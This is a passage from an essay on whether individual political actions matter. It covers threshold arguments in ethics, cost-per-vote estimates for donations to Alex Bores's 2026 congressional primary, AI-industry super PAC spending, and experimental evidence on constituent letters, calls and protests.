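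Hedden's answer relies on uncertainty about what other people will do. Suppose there are n possible letter writers, including Dana, and the number of others who write is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. The total is then equally likely to be anything from 1 to n if she writes, and anything from 0 to n − 1 if she doesn't. Totals from 1 to n − 1 have the same chance either way, so writing only swaps a 1 in n chance of no letters for a 1 in n chance of letters from everyone. If everyone writing is better than no one writing, she should write. The argument depends on a disputed rule for choosing between options that are on a par, and it gets weaker as Dana learns more about the other writers.

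Nefsky's vagueness objection probably matters less in politics than in the desert example, because an amendment passes or fails and a senator votes yes or no. How strongly a senator feels about the bill before the vote is vaguer, but Hedden and Chappell have good reasons to think that small changes in that feeling are real.

### Slack

In *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2018) grants that most cases about food contain sharp thresholds, but objects that the response to crossing one can be smaller than Kagan assumes. A company that sells 1,000 fewer chickens than it expected might raise only 300 fewer and look for new buyers for the rest.

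The same could be true of the senator's office. Perhaps 50,000 letters would win an amendment worth $1 million, an average of $20 a letter. But if the first thousand letters only get everyone a form reply, the letter that completes that thousand is worth almost nothing.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, goes further and denies that the expected effect of a single act can be inferred from the average effect. In his example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement. He sells between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, always prints 20,000, and sells the leftovers to a neighbor who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. A single purchase could therefore trigger 5,000 extra T-shirts, but a customer who knows all this also knows that sales will almost certainly stay well below 18,000. If monthly sales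 follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, it would take about 16 million purchases to add one expected T-shirt to Richard's output.

Richard's unsold shirts are a buffer that absorbs small changes before they reach the outcome. Budolfson finds buffers throughout the meat trade. Supermarkets send expired meat to dog food plants, and ranchers who face bad prices may feed their cattle less instead of raising fewer. Budolfson argues that these buffers don't have to be large as long as they are reliable. If they are, a shopper's chance of affecting production can shrink much faster than the possible effect grows.

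Hedden replies that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. If buffers make a chicken farm respond to every 100,000 purchases instead of every 1,000, a shopper has a smaller chance of a larger effect, and the two may balance. Effects that seem to vanish can also appear later, since a rancher who earns less this year has less to invest next year. Hedden also stresses that shoppers know far less than Richard's customer, who knows Richard's sales history and exact trigger. Hardly anyone could say even roughly where the thresholds lie in the world's chicken supply, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could.

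Chappell replies in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* that Budolfson's argument works if demand is stable, because a shopper can then be confident that the threshold is far away. But a social movement tries to change what many people do. Someone moved by its arguments has some reason to think that others will be too, and so shouldn't be sure that the threshold will stay out of reach.

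Budolfson is right that an average effect doesn't determine the expected effect of one more act, and Hedden agrees that no argument could show otherwise without empirical evidence. But Budolfson's claim that the expected effect is usually close to zero depends on facts about particular systems. A contribution can also be worthwhile even if its expected effect is well below the average. Hedden notes that if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, buying a chicken is wrong even if it adds only a hundredth of a chicken to production. Similarly, if Dana's time and stamp cost her $5, her letter is worth sending as long as its expected benefit is at least $5, a quarter of the $20 average.

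Political offices may be a harder case for Hedden than chicken farms. In a footnote, Hedden concedes that not knowing the thresholds doesn't help if someone has deliberately set them away from normal demand, as Richard might. A senator's staff know roughly how much mail they get in an ordinary week. If they pay attention only when the volume is far above normal, they have set a threshold that the mail won't reach in most weeks, and Dana can work that out without knowing the exact number. A letter sent during an organized campaign has a much better chance of triggering a response, since the campaign is meant to push the volume above normal. Researchers can measure how offices respond to their mail.

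### When someone else would do it

Even a contribution that gets past every buffer may add nothing if someone else would have made it anyway. Venkatesh illustrates this problem, called pre-emption, with George, a fictional chemist from a 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George is offered a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks the work is wrong, but another chemist will do the same research if he refuses. Pre-emption can therefore apply even to a large contribution, since George's work would have a large effect on the world.

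Venkatesh thinks pre-emption affects many everyday choices too. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, companies buy a limited number of permits to emit carbon. If one household uses less energy, its suppliers may need fewer permits, and other companies can buy the spare ones and emit the same amount. The economist and philosopher John Broome has estimated that a drive in an SUV does about $1 of expected harm, and Venkatesh argues that pre-emption makes the true figure lower. The figure is probably still above zero, because many emissions need no permit.

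In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky recounts a related argument from Budolfson about timing. If one car trip pushes the atmosphere over a dangerous threshold, someone else's trip would have done so a moment later. Nefsky replies that global emissions may eventually peak, and if they peak exactly at a threshold, every trip made a difference. That would be a remarkable coincidence. But the count of letters to a committee always stops, because the committee votes. If the total stops at exactly 1,000, no later letter could have replaced Dana's.

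Pre-emption could still reduce the value of her letter in other ways. Suppose an advocacy group has promised the office 1,000 letters and will keep phoning its members until it has them. Dana's letter then adds nothing to the total and only saves the group a phone call. If there is only a 70% chance that the group would have replaced her, her letter, otherwise worth $20, is worth $6, plus whatever the group does with the time it saves. She could avoid the problem by writing something nobody else on the list would write, such as an account of how the bill would affect the small firms whose books she keeps.

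Hedden's and Chappell's replies about hidden thresholds don't answer this objection, because Dana could know that someone else is ready to take her place without knowing where the thresholds are. Whether anyone is ready is a question of fact, like the office's threshold and the reliability of its buffers, and she could partly answer it by asking the group. But the dispute between Nefsky and Hedden over the thousand switches is about the logic of vague words and comparisons, so more information about Senate offices wouldn't settle it.

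### Private habits or public policy?

Some philosophers think that private efforts against climate change are futile and that the real duty is political. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong says people may enjoy a Sunday drive in a gas guzzler while they work to make such drives illegal. In an unpublished paper, Budolfson says that individuals must favor effective climate policy but don't have to cut their emissions. By the same reasoning, someone who fears the AI industry could keep paying for a chatbot, as long as she pressed Congress to regulate it.

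Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, replies that if one person's driving is too insignificant to matter, so is one person's political action. Freiman gives the chance of one vote deciding a presidential election as 1 in 60 million, and adds that a climate march would have been just as effective with one marcher fewer. Voting well also requires people to learn what the candidates propose, judge whether it would work and correct for their own biases. Freiman cites a 2009 survey in which more Americans thought that cap-and-trade regulated Wall Street than knew it was about emissions.

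Budolfson tries to separate the two duties by imagining a stampede that is killing bystanders. Anyone who stops running will be trampled to death. But each runner has a button, and the stampede will end peacefully if more than half of them press theirs. The runners surely have to press their buttons, even though they don't have to stop running. Freiman answers that the example leaves out the odds and the effort involved. If one press had a 1 in 60 million chance of ending the stampede, and a runner had to keep pressing all Saturday, the duty to press would look much more doubtful.

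Budolfson also suggests that a vote could tip an election, whereas the chance that one person's emissions will tip the climate into catastrophe is too small to matter. Budolfson says this is about as likely as a daily cup of tea causing the catastrophe. Freiman applies the same reasoning to voting. If people may ignore tiny risks for ordinary pleasures, they may also spend the weekend at the beach instead of studying the candidates. Freiman takes no position on whether anyone has to cut emissions, and claims only that people have both duties or neither.

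In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye also treats voting for climate policy and changing personal habits alike, but draws the opposite conclusion, that small chances of large effects can give people reasons to do both.

Freiman's argument works against anyone who dismisses private action just because its chance of mattering is tiny. It works less well against someone who multiplies the chance by the stakes, because the products can differ greatly. In Jason Brennan's invented election, the better result was worth $33 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it is worth about $275, after the usual halving for ties. That is far more than Broome's $1 for a drive. But a voter who values her time at $25 an hour would use up the $275 in 11 hours of studying the candidates. In a state as safe as New York, the vote would be worth much less.

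## What does a political donation buy?

Dana votes in a safe district, but she can send her $300 anywhere in the country. In October 2025 she might have given it to Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He had just entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the longtime member, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June 2026 Democratic primary was almost certain to take the seat. One person could legally give Bores up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election.

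Donors rarely know what such a gift achieves, but one of them, Eric Neyman, published an estimate of what it would cost to raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Neyman had set up a working group to rank political donations by how much they improve the long-term future. This was an advocate's estimate, since Neyman supported Bores and planned to give the full $7,000, but Neyman stated each assumption, and others could check them.

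### The price of a percentage point

Campaigns use donations to win votes, and a few extra votes matter only if the race is close. Neyman's basic formula was

cost of one percentage point = cost of 1,000 votes ÷ chance, in percent, that 1,000 votes decide the race

For the cost of a vote, Neyman started from a rule of thumb that $100 of advertising and flyers wins one more vote in a primary without much media attention. Neyman admitted to having no good source for this, only figures that experts mention in passing and some checks with trusted people. Neyman then tripled it, partly because advertising costs more in New York. At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000. (These are net votes. Persuading a supporter of the front-runner to switch counts as two, because the rival also loses one.)

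Those votes would change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose by fewer than 1,000. For a first rough guess, Neyman assumed the winning margin was equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 points, which gave a 1 in 30 chance that it would be under one point. There were three serious candidates at the time, so Bores had a two-in-three chance of being in the top two and, if he was, an even chance of being the one who narrowly lost.

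1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%

Neyman then ran a simulation in which the vote shares varied at random around a forecast of 35% for Micah Lasher, another state legislator, and 25% for Bores. Bores lost by less than a percentage point in 1.45% of the runs. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes would be about 1.1 points. That put the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.

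Neyman then counted money that arrived before the end of 2025 double, and money that arrived on launch day two and a half times, because early money helps win endorsements as well as buy advertisements. Politicians and unions prefer to endorse candidates who look as if they can win, and a large first fundraising total helps to persuade them. Neyman also took off about 10% because the more Bores raised, the more the AI industry's super PAC might spend to beat him.

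| Step | Launch day | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 extra votes at $300 each | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost per percentage point, given a 1.6% chance that they decide the race | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| After the bonus for early money | $75,000 | $95,000 |
| After allowing for provoked opposition | $85,000 | $105,000 |

If each $105,000 raised Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, Dana's $300 would have had about a 1 in 35,000 chance of putting him in Congress. It would have had the effect of one extra vote in a district where she couldn't vote, plus some added benefit from giving early. By Barnett's method, her own vote in a competitive House race has at least a 1 in 600,000 chance of deciding the winner. Her vote's chance could be higher, so the gap may be smaller, but donors have an advantage over voters because they can choose a close race with few voters and a candidate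 who cares about their issue.

Dana's gift would also have been fairly hard to replace. A billionaire who has already given a campaign the legal maximum can't give it another $300 to cover a shortfall. He can give to a super PAC instead, but its money buys less advertising. In the 45 days before a primary, broadcasters must offer their lowest rate to candidates but not to super PACs. So the worry about pre-emption applies less to small gifts to candidates than to gifts to a super PAC with rich backers.

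### How firm is that price?

Michael Dickens, who writes about cost-effective giving, thought the model's structure was very reasonable and rebuilt the model using ranges instead of single numbers. The replication used Neyman's rough guess about the margin instead of the simulation, so its central inputs imply a 1.2% chance that 1,000 votes would decide the race, compared with Neyman's 1.6%. That difference alone would raise the unadjusted price from $190,000 to about $243,000 a point.

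The ranges made a much bigger difference. For money given in 2025 after launch day, Dickens's 50% interval ran from $36,000 to $380,000 a point, so Dickens thought the true figure was as likely to be inside that range as outside it. Across that range, Dana's $300 would have between a 1 in 127,000 and a 1 in 12,000 chance of changing the result. Neyman's interval was much narrower, with a top about four times its bottom.

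Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the cost of a vote. After a quick search of the research, Dickens agreed that $100 was a sensible guess for an average race and $300 for New York, but gave a 50% range whose upper end was ten times its lower end. The next largest sources were the bonus for early money and the 10% discount for provoking opposition. Dickens described both figures as completely made up and suspected that the discount was too small.

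Both models cover only the election result. To estimate how much a donation improves AI policy, someone would also have to estimate how one member changes the laws that Congress passes and how much good those laws do. Neyman guessed that electing Bores would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000, but that guess depends on several personal judgments about AI that are much harder to check than campaign costs such as the price of a flyer.

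### What changed by April

Two months before the primary, Neyman published a revised estimate that a further $3,500 would win Bores about five votes, at $700 each, and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. On launch day, the same amount would have raised it by a little over 0.04 points.

Bores had raised more than Neyman expected, and outside groups were spending far more on the race. Each new dollar therefore paid for advertisements aimed at people who had already seen plenty. Donations also no longer earned the bonus for early money, because the last quarterly fundraising report before the primary had closed on March 31. In October, Neyman had recommended giving the full $7,000, because the half meant for the general election would make the campaign look strong and donors would get it back if Bores lost the primary. By April that half served almost no purpose,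 so Neyman recommended $3,500.

The race still looked close, and Neyman now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, up from 20%. An extra vote was therefore a little more likely to change the outcome, but not by enough to make up for the higher price.

Dana's $300 would have bought less than half a vote by then, and a chance of roughly 1 in 117,000 of changing the result. Groups of donors could still do something noticeable. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists 56 contributions to Bores from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000 in all. At Neyman's April price, that much money would add about half a percentage point to his chance of winning. At the 2025 price it would add nearly two. (Employees of OpenAI gave him $57,500, even though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the campaign against him.)

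### Bores loses

Lasher won the primary on June 23 with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came third with 10%.

Bores's loss is weak evidence about Neyman's estimate, which had always made a loss the most likely result. Suppose Dana trusted two forecasters equally, and one gave Bores a 30% chance of winning while the other gave him 10%. They therefore put the chance of a loss at 70% and 90%. After the loss, she should trust the second forecaster a little more, at 56% to 44%. She would need to see Neyman's methods applied to dozens of races to find out whether they are any good.

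She can learn a bit more from the margin. If turnout was near the 90,000 that Neyman expected, four points is about 3,700 votes. At five votes for every $3,500, closing that gap would have taken about 740 more donors giving the primary maximum, and probably more, because later dollars buy fewer votes than earlier ones. None of those 740 could have changed the result alone. But donors didn't know the margin in advance, and they were paying for the chance that it would be tiny.

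In working out the 10% discount, Neyman assumed that an opposing super PAC would spend about $2 million on the race. Think Big, the arm of the Leading the Future network that works in Democratic races, spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tracker with links to Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. In the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), Think Big's running total for the race was $6.47 million on June 10, so a final figure of about $8 million is plausible.

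The total spent in support of Bores is less certain. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to count $21.3 million from the two networks together, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. A separate super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent nearly $2 million on Bores (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026), which may explain the difference.

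The AI groups spent more for Bores than against him, and he still lost. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million into helping Lasher, twice what he had promised by April, and Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed Lasher. Because all of this could have affected the result, nobody can tell from it whether Think Big's attacks made a difference.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Neyman had argued in April that the attacks were raising Bores's chances by bringing him sympathetic national coverage. Both wanted the attacks to fail, and Bores would probably have become better known anyway. But if they are right,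 Neyman should have raised the estimated value of a donation to account for provoked opposition, rather than cutting it by 10%.

### Bores or Lasher

A donation that puts Bores in Congress also keeps Lasher out, so its value depends on how much better Bores would be than Lasher. Their positions on AI were unusually close. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios, and he campaigned on AI safety too. The two would probably have voted the same way on most AI bills.

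The case for preferring Bores therefore depended on what a House member does besides voting. Neyman expected him to work on the wording of AI bills, sponsor a major one when the politics allowed, and perhaps get $1 billion for AI safety into the $7 trillion federal budget. Neyman also thought Bores might be the only member of Congress to make AI safety a priority. That now looks wrong, since Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who also wrote state AI laws, won their seats. A third specialist would probably add less than the first.

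At Neyman's price of $105,000 per percentage point, a donation is worth its cost if having Bores instead of Lasher is worth at least $10.5 million to the public. At the April price of about $350,000 a point, the threshold is $35 million. The threshold is the same for a $300 donation as for a $3,500 one, because the size of the donation cancels out.

Bores would clear the April bar if he made the hypothetical federal AI law from the voting example, worth $34 billion, about 0.1 percentage points more likely to pass than Lasher would. That seems achievable for a member who specializes in AI, although Lasher knows the RAISE Act well and will now sit in the majority. A donor who instead compared Bores with a typical House Democrat could have overestimated the value of the gift several times over, and a better voting model would not have corrected the mistake.

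Someone who thinks the RAISE Act was a bad law can do the same calculation for Think Big's $8.16 million. At most, the money helped replace the law's author with one of its co-sponsors. If the aim was to change how the 12th district votes on AI, the money was very badly spent.

Neyman thought Leading the Future instead wanted to make an example of Bores so that other politicians would avoid the issue, as the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had done with Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate race. Neyman's contacts in Washington said in April that the strategy was working. By the fall there were signs that it had backfired. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future amid protests from the company's staff, NDTV Profit reports, and one of the network's best-known Democratic donors distanced himself from it.

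### Does campaign money change votes?

Candidates who spend more usually win, but this is poor evidence that money wins votes, because donors like to back likely winners. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by studying pairs of House candidates who ran against each other more than once. If one of them spends more the second time, a change in the result can't be due to one being the more talented politician. Levitt found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point. In a race with 200,000 voters, that is at least $150 a vote, or close to $400 in today's money, which is roughly similar to Neyman's $300.

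Experiments give a cleaner answer, since researchers choose at random who hears from a campaign. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on whether mailings, phone calls, visits and advertisements change which candidate people choose in a general election. The average effect was zero. Most voters can go by the party label in these elections, and campaign mail is unlikely to change their minds. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where the candidates share a party.

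Timing also matters, because the effect of advertising can fade quickly. During the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Rick Perry's campaign let political scientists randomize where and when its early television advertisements ran. The advertisements raised Perry's support considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. If that is typical, money spent on advertising eight months before a primary is mostly wasted. This doesn't undermine the extra value Neyman assigns to early donations, because he bases it on endorsements, which don't fade in a week. But no experiment has measured how many endorsements an extra $100,000 brings in.

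Even in a primary, a lot of money may not be enough to win. In 2022 a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon who wanted to prevent pandemics. Flynn finished second, with about half as many votes as the winner. Some of his donors concluded that they should have checked whether voters liked him before asking how much another dollar would help. Unlike Flynn, Bores had won elections to the state legislature.

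The research suggests that Dana's donation would do more in a primary than in a general election. A donation to a House candidate in October of an election year may pay for messages that persuade almost nobody, though it could still help get supporters to the polls.

### Ten out of 17 and 41 out of 48

Donors who don't want to pick candidates themselves can give to a super PAC, and may judge it by its record. NDTV Profit reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed in 2026 won their elections, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled at the time. Leading the Future looks like the better investment because its win rate was 85%, compared with 59% for Public First.

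But a group can get a high win rate by backing people who were going to win anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of the 48 candidates were in safe seats and had a 98% chance of winning without any help, while the other eight had a 25% chance. The expected number of wins would be

40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2

A network with those candidates could expect to win 41 races without spending anything. A donor needs to know how many extra races the money won, which is hard to see in a single year even with good forecasts. In the invented example, luck alone would typically move the total by one or two seats, so nobody could tell if the money had won one extra race.

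The actual spending followed a similar pattern. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a WIRED finding that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. Among those candidates, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a heavily Republican state. A week before the election, Sledge analyzed federal records and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than 40% of it on the fight over Bores.

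Public First's lower rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. If its 17 candidates had an even chance on average, it could expect eight or nine wins without spending anything, and ten could easily be luck. Its money was more likely to matter in races like that of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary with its support. But her win doesn't prove that the money was decisive, since she was already a member of the House and had other advantages.

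### Money for people who will win anyway

Donating to safe candidates can make sense even though they have little need to persuade voters. Once elected, they will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped them.

Kalla and Broockman tested part of this idea in an experiment published in 2016. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its members and the legislator to discuss a bill. All the members who wanted to attend were campaign donors. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials, such as the legislator or the chief of staff, made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew that the visitors were donors.

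Because the offices were assigned at random, donors' having better connections or asking more politely can't explain the difference. But the experiment measured who came to the meeting, not how anyone voted afterward. It also doesn't show how much access $300 buys compared with the roughly $600,000 that Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent on Representative Jimmy Panetta of California. Panetta now says that federal AI legislation should preserve American innovation and competitiveness, which is close to the network's position, though he may well have believed it already.

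Access is probably more useful to people who want to stop a law than to people who want to pass one, because opponents can block a federal AI bill at any one stage, while supporters have to get it through all of them. A dollar spent on access may therefore do more for opponents.

Elected officials can also accept donors' help and then disappoint them. The political network Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then publicly supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

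## What can letters, protests and volunteering change?

Dana can't outspend Leading the Future, but she has six free hours a month. She could use them to tell a legislator what a constituent wants, which helps only if the legislator doesn't already know. She could join a march, which may convince legislators that they will lose votes if they ignore AI. She could also try to change her neighbors' minds, or get people who already agree with her to write letters. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly on bills and movements unrelated to AI.

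### Three emails or 22 phone calls

For an experiment published in 2009, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition asked its supporters to email only one group. Magee (2020) reports in *Experiments in Advocacy* that the emails had a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes. Michael Dickens, in *Writing Your Representatives*, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from an average of about three emails per legislator.

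A 20-point effect is suspiciously large, even though three emails may be a lot in New Hampshire, where each legislator represents only about 3,000 people. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically move the gap by about nine points, so the true effect could easily be half as big.

In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested whether calls from constituents affected legislators' votes on an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator. The researchers randomly assigned 148 legislators to receive 22, 33, 65 or no calls. Legislators in the groups that got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, but 65 calls worked no better than 22.

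*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that a handful of calls is enough because state legislators rarely hear from constituents about most issues. The experiment can't show what a single call adds, because the smallest group got 22. Dana may matter quite a bit if she is one of the first few callers, but the Michigan results suggest that she adds nothing if she is the 50th. The office's attention would then be a buffer of the kind Budolfson described.

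The number of messages also means less than it used to. John Cluverius argues in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* that 10,000 emails now cost a group about as much to produce as 100, so legislators' staff have had to find new ways to interpret them. A letter that Dana writes herself at least shows that she cared enough to spend an hour on it. In a survey that Dickens cites, senior congressional staff said they gave individual letters more weight than form letters, though they would probably have said so whether or not it was true.

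Legislators seem to respond when they learn what their constituents think. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Alexander Coppock later estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large because the survey results had spread between like-minded legislators. But Coppock (2016) reported a coding error and withdrew that conclusion in a correction to *Information Spillovers*.

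A poll may also show a legislator that the district disagrees with the person who paid for it. Dana's letter is much weaker evidence of public opinion than a poll, because people who write letters aren't typical voters. Members of Congress have already seen polls in which most Americans say AI is moving too fast. They would learn little from a letter repeating that, but they might learn something from one about how quickly a company should have to report an incident.

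*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen state legislators expert information about pending bills. The lobbyists did not increase legislators' public support for the bills in any of the experiments. In the first, a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature briefed members in person on veterans' bills, and they were no more likely to cosponsor them. When a legislative employee gave other members the same briefing, cosponsorship rose by about four points. The information was evidently useful, but members seem to have trusted it less from an advocate.

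The other three experiments are weaker evidence. The lobbyists sent their research by email or post, and the researchers counted how many legislators tweeted their support. In the last experiment, no legislator did, whether or not the lobbyist had written to them.

These results don't contradict Bergan's, because Camp and colleagues tested lobbyists rather than constituents. The lobbyists also came in late, when the text of the bills was largely settled. If Dana wants to explain what a reporting rule would do to small firms, she should probably write to the committee's staff while they are still drafting it.

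### Would this work on an AI bill?

Bergan expects constituents' messages to matter less on issues that are highly publicized and polarizing. Michigan's anti-bullying bill got little press, and the parties had no clear positions on it. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act has already drawn in the White House, the industry and the states.

Most state AI bills are probably closer to the Michigan bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill this year that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and that he plans to bring it back. A few calls to his colleagues from their constituents might make a difference. Dana's member of the New York State Assembly represents about 135,000 people, compared with roughly 90,000 for a member of Michigan's House.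 Her US senators each represent 20 million.

Dickens used the two Bergan experiments to estimate how many messages it takes, on average, to change the outcome of one vote. The median estimates were 17,000 for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. Suppose the second figure held for the hypothetical AI law worth $34 billion, again with a 1 in 5 chance that everyone else whose approval it needs goes along. One letter would then be worth

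$34 billion × 1/5 ÷ 2.2 million ≈ $3,090

That is over a thousand times the $2.61 from the voting example, and it is probably much too high. Dickens thinks members of Congress may each get 3,000 messages a week, or about 83 million a year together. If one message in 2.2 million changed the outcome of a vote, they would change about 38 outcomes a year. That is hard to believe, since many of the messages are form letters or requests for help with a passport. The estimate also applies results from two low-profile state bills to Congress.

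But Dana's letter is still worth about $31, instead of $3,090, if its chance of success is a hundred times lower than Dickens estimated, as long as she sends it to someone who hasn't made up their mind.

### Rain on Tax Day

Protests are harder to study because big crowds gather where people already support the cause. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter*, used the weather to get around this. On April 15, 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in more than 500 places across the United States, and fewer people went where it rained. After the researchers allowed for how rainy each county usually is, rain that day was close to random, so they could treat differences between wet and dry counties as effects of the rallies.

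In the 2010 midterms, the share of the population voting Republican was about one percentage point higher in the dry counties. The researchers estimated that each extra protester led to about 12 extra Republican votes, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 21. Rain on other dates didn't predict the results nearly as well, so the link is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Members of Congress from districts where it didn't rain on the rallies also voted slightly more conservatively in 2009 and 2010. By 2010 the difference was a little under one of the 24 votes the American Conservative Union used to rate them.

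The movement also grew. For every 100 protesters in 2009, the estimates imply about six more local organizers, nearly 40 more protesters a year later and $190 in donations to one Tea Party committee. Because the effects were local and lasted well over a year, Madestam and colleagues think people changed their views and habits by meeting each other. Politicians judging voters' views by crowd size can't be the whole explanation, since a crowd kept small by rain isn't evidence of what voters believe.

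Dickens reviewed this and similar studies in *Do Protests Work?* and is 90% confident that protests work in some settings. Dickens discloses having donated to PauseAI US, which organizes AI protests. Studies of the first Earth Day and the 2017 Women's March also found positive effects. But a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed an important check, because rain in the weeks before the protests also seemed to affect the election. Research on the 1960s found that violent protests reduced votes for their cause.

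Marches about AI have been much smaller than the Tea Party rallies, which drew an average of about 815 protesters per county in 542 counties. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that more than 300 people marched in London in February 2026 and that hundreds marched there again later. In San Francisco, about 400 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on July 11, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). They wanted each company's chief executive to promise to pause if every other major lab did the same. None of the companies responded directly.

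Still, the San Francisco march drew twice as many people as a similar one in March, and one more person is easier to notice among 400 than among half a million. The larger difference is that Tea Party supporters could vote for a party that wanted much the same things. Neither major American party has adopted a pause as its policy, so 12 extra votes per marcher might not help the marchers even if the Tea Party figure applied to them.

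### Fear and follow-up

Persuading people that a problem is serious can make them less likely to do anything about it. Magee describes two experiments by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline with 101,451 people on an environmental group's email list. Some emails included an extra paragraph on how climate change would threaten either the reader's food or the reader's health. Both paragraphs made people more concerned about the climate but cut the number who signed a petition, by 15% and 13%. The researchers think that frightened people become less generous with their time and money.

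Marchers in London talked about human extinction, a much more serious threat than expensive food. Only a test with AI messages could show whether their message backfires, because people may react differently to a threat to everyone than to a threat to their own meals. Still, a group that chooses its slogans by polling alone could end up with a worried public and fewer volunteers.

A message's effect also depends on who delivers it. In an experiment by Adam Berinsky, a false rumor about "death panels" cut support for President Obama's health care law from 51% to 42%. A correction from a Republican raised support to 48%, while one from a Democrat lowered it to 37%. Warnings about AI might therefore be more persuasive from people who make money from it, and warnings about overregulation from people who don't.

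Recruiting people who already agree looks more promising. The political scientist Hahrie Han tested different ways of inviting members of a health care group to an event. Of those who got a standard phone call, 1.4% came, compared with 11% of those whose caller mentioned their past involvement and asked for their advice. If Dana made 100 calls of the second kind for a local AI group, nearly ten more people might come than if she used the standard script. At five minutes each, the calls would take about eight hours.

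Recruiting people helps only if what they do changes something. In 2019 the campaign for a second Brexit referendum tested different emails on 119,362 supporters. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues found in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* that emailing supporters got more of them to write to their members of Parliament, but Britain still left the European Union a few months later. Whether Dana has a duty to organize others is a separate question from whether she would be good at it.

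### Hours or dollars?

Two months before the Bores primary, Neyman guessed that volunteers would win about one net vote for every five to ten hours of phoning or canvassing, but admitted that the canvassing figure was not well informed. Talking to acquaintances in the district might win about one vote an hour, since people are more likely to listen to someone they know.

| What Dana gives | Net votes for Bores | Chance of changing the result |
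|---|---|---|
| $300 in April | 0.4 | 1 in 117,000 |
| 12 hours of phoning strangers | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1 in 42,000 to 1 in 21,000 |
| 3 hours with acquaintances in the district | 3 | 1 in 17,000 |

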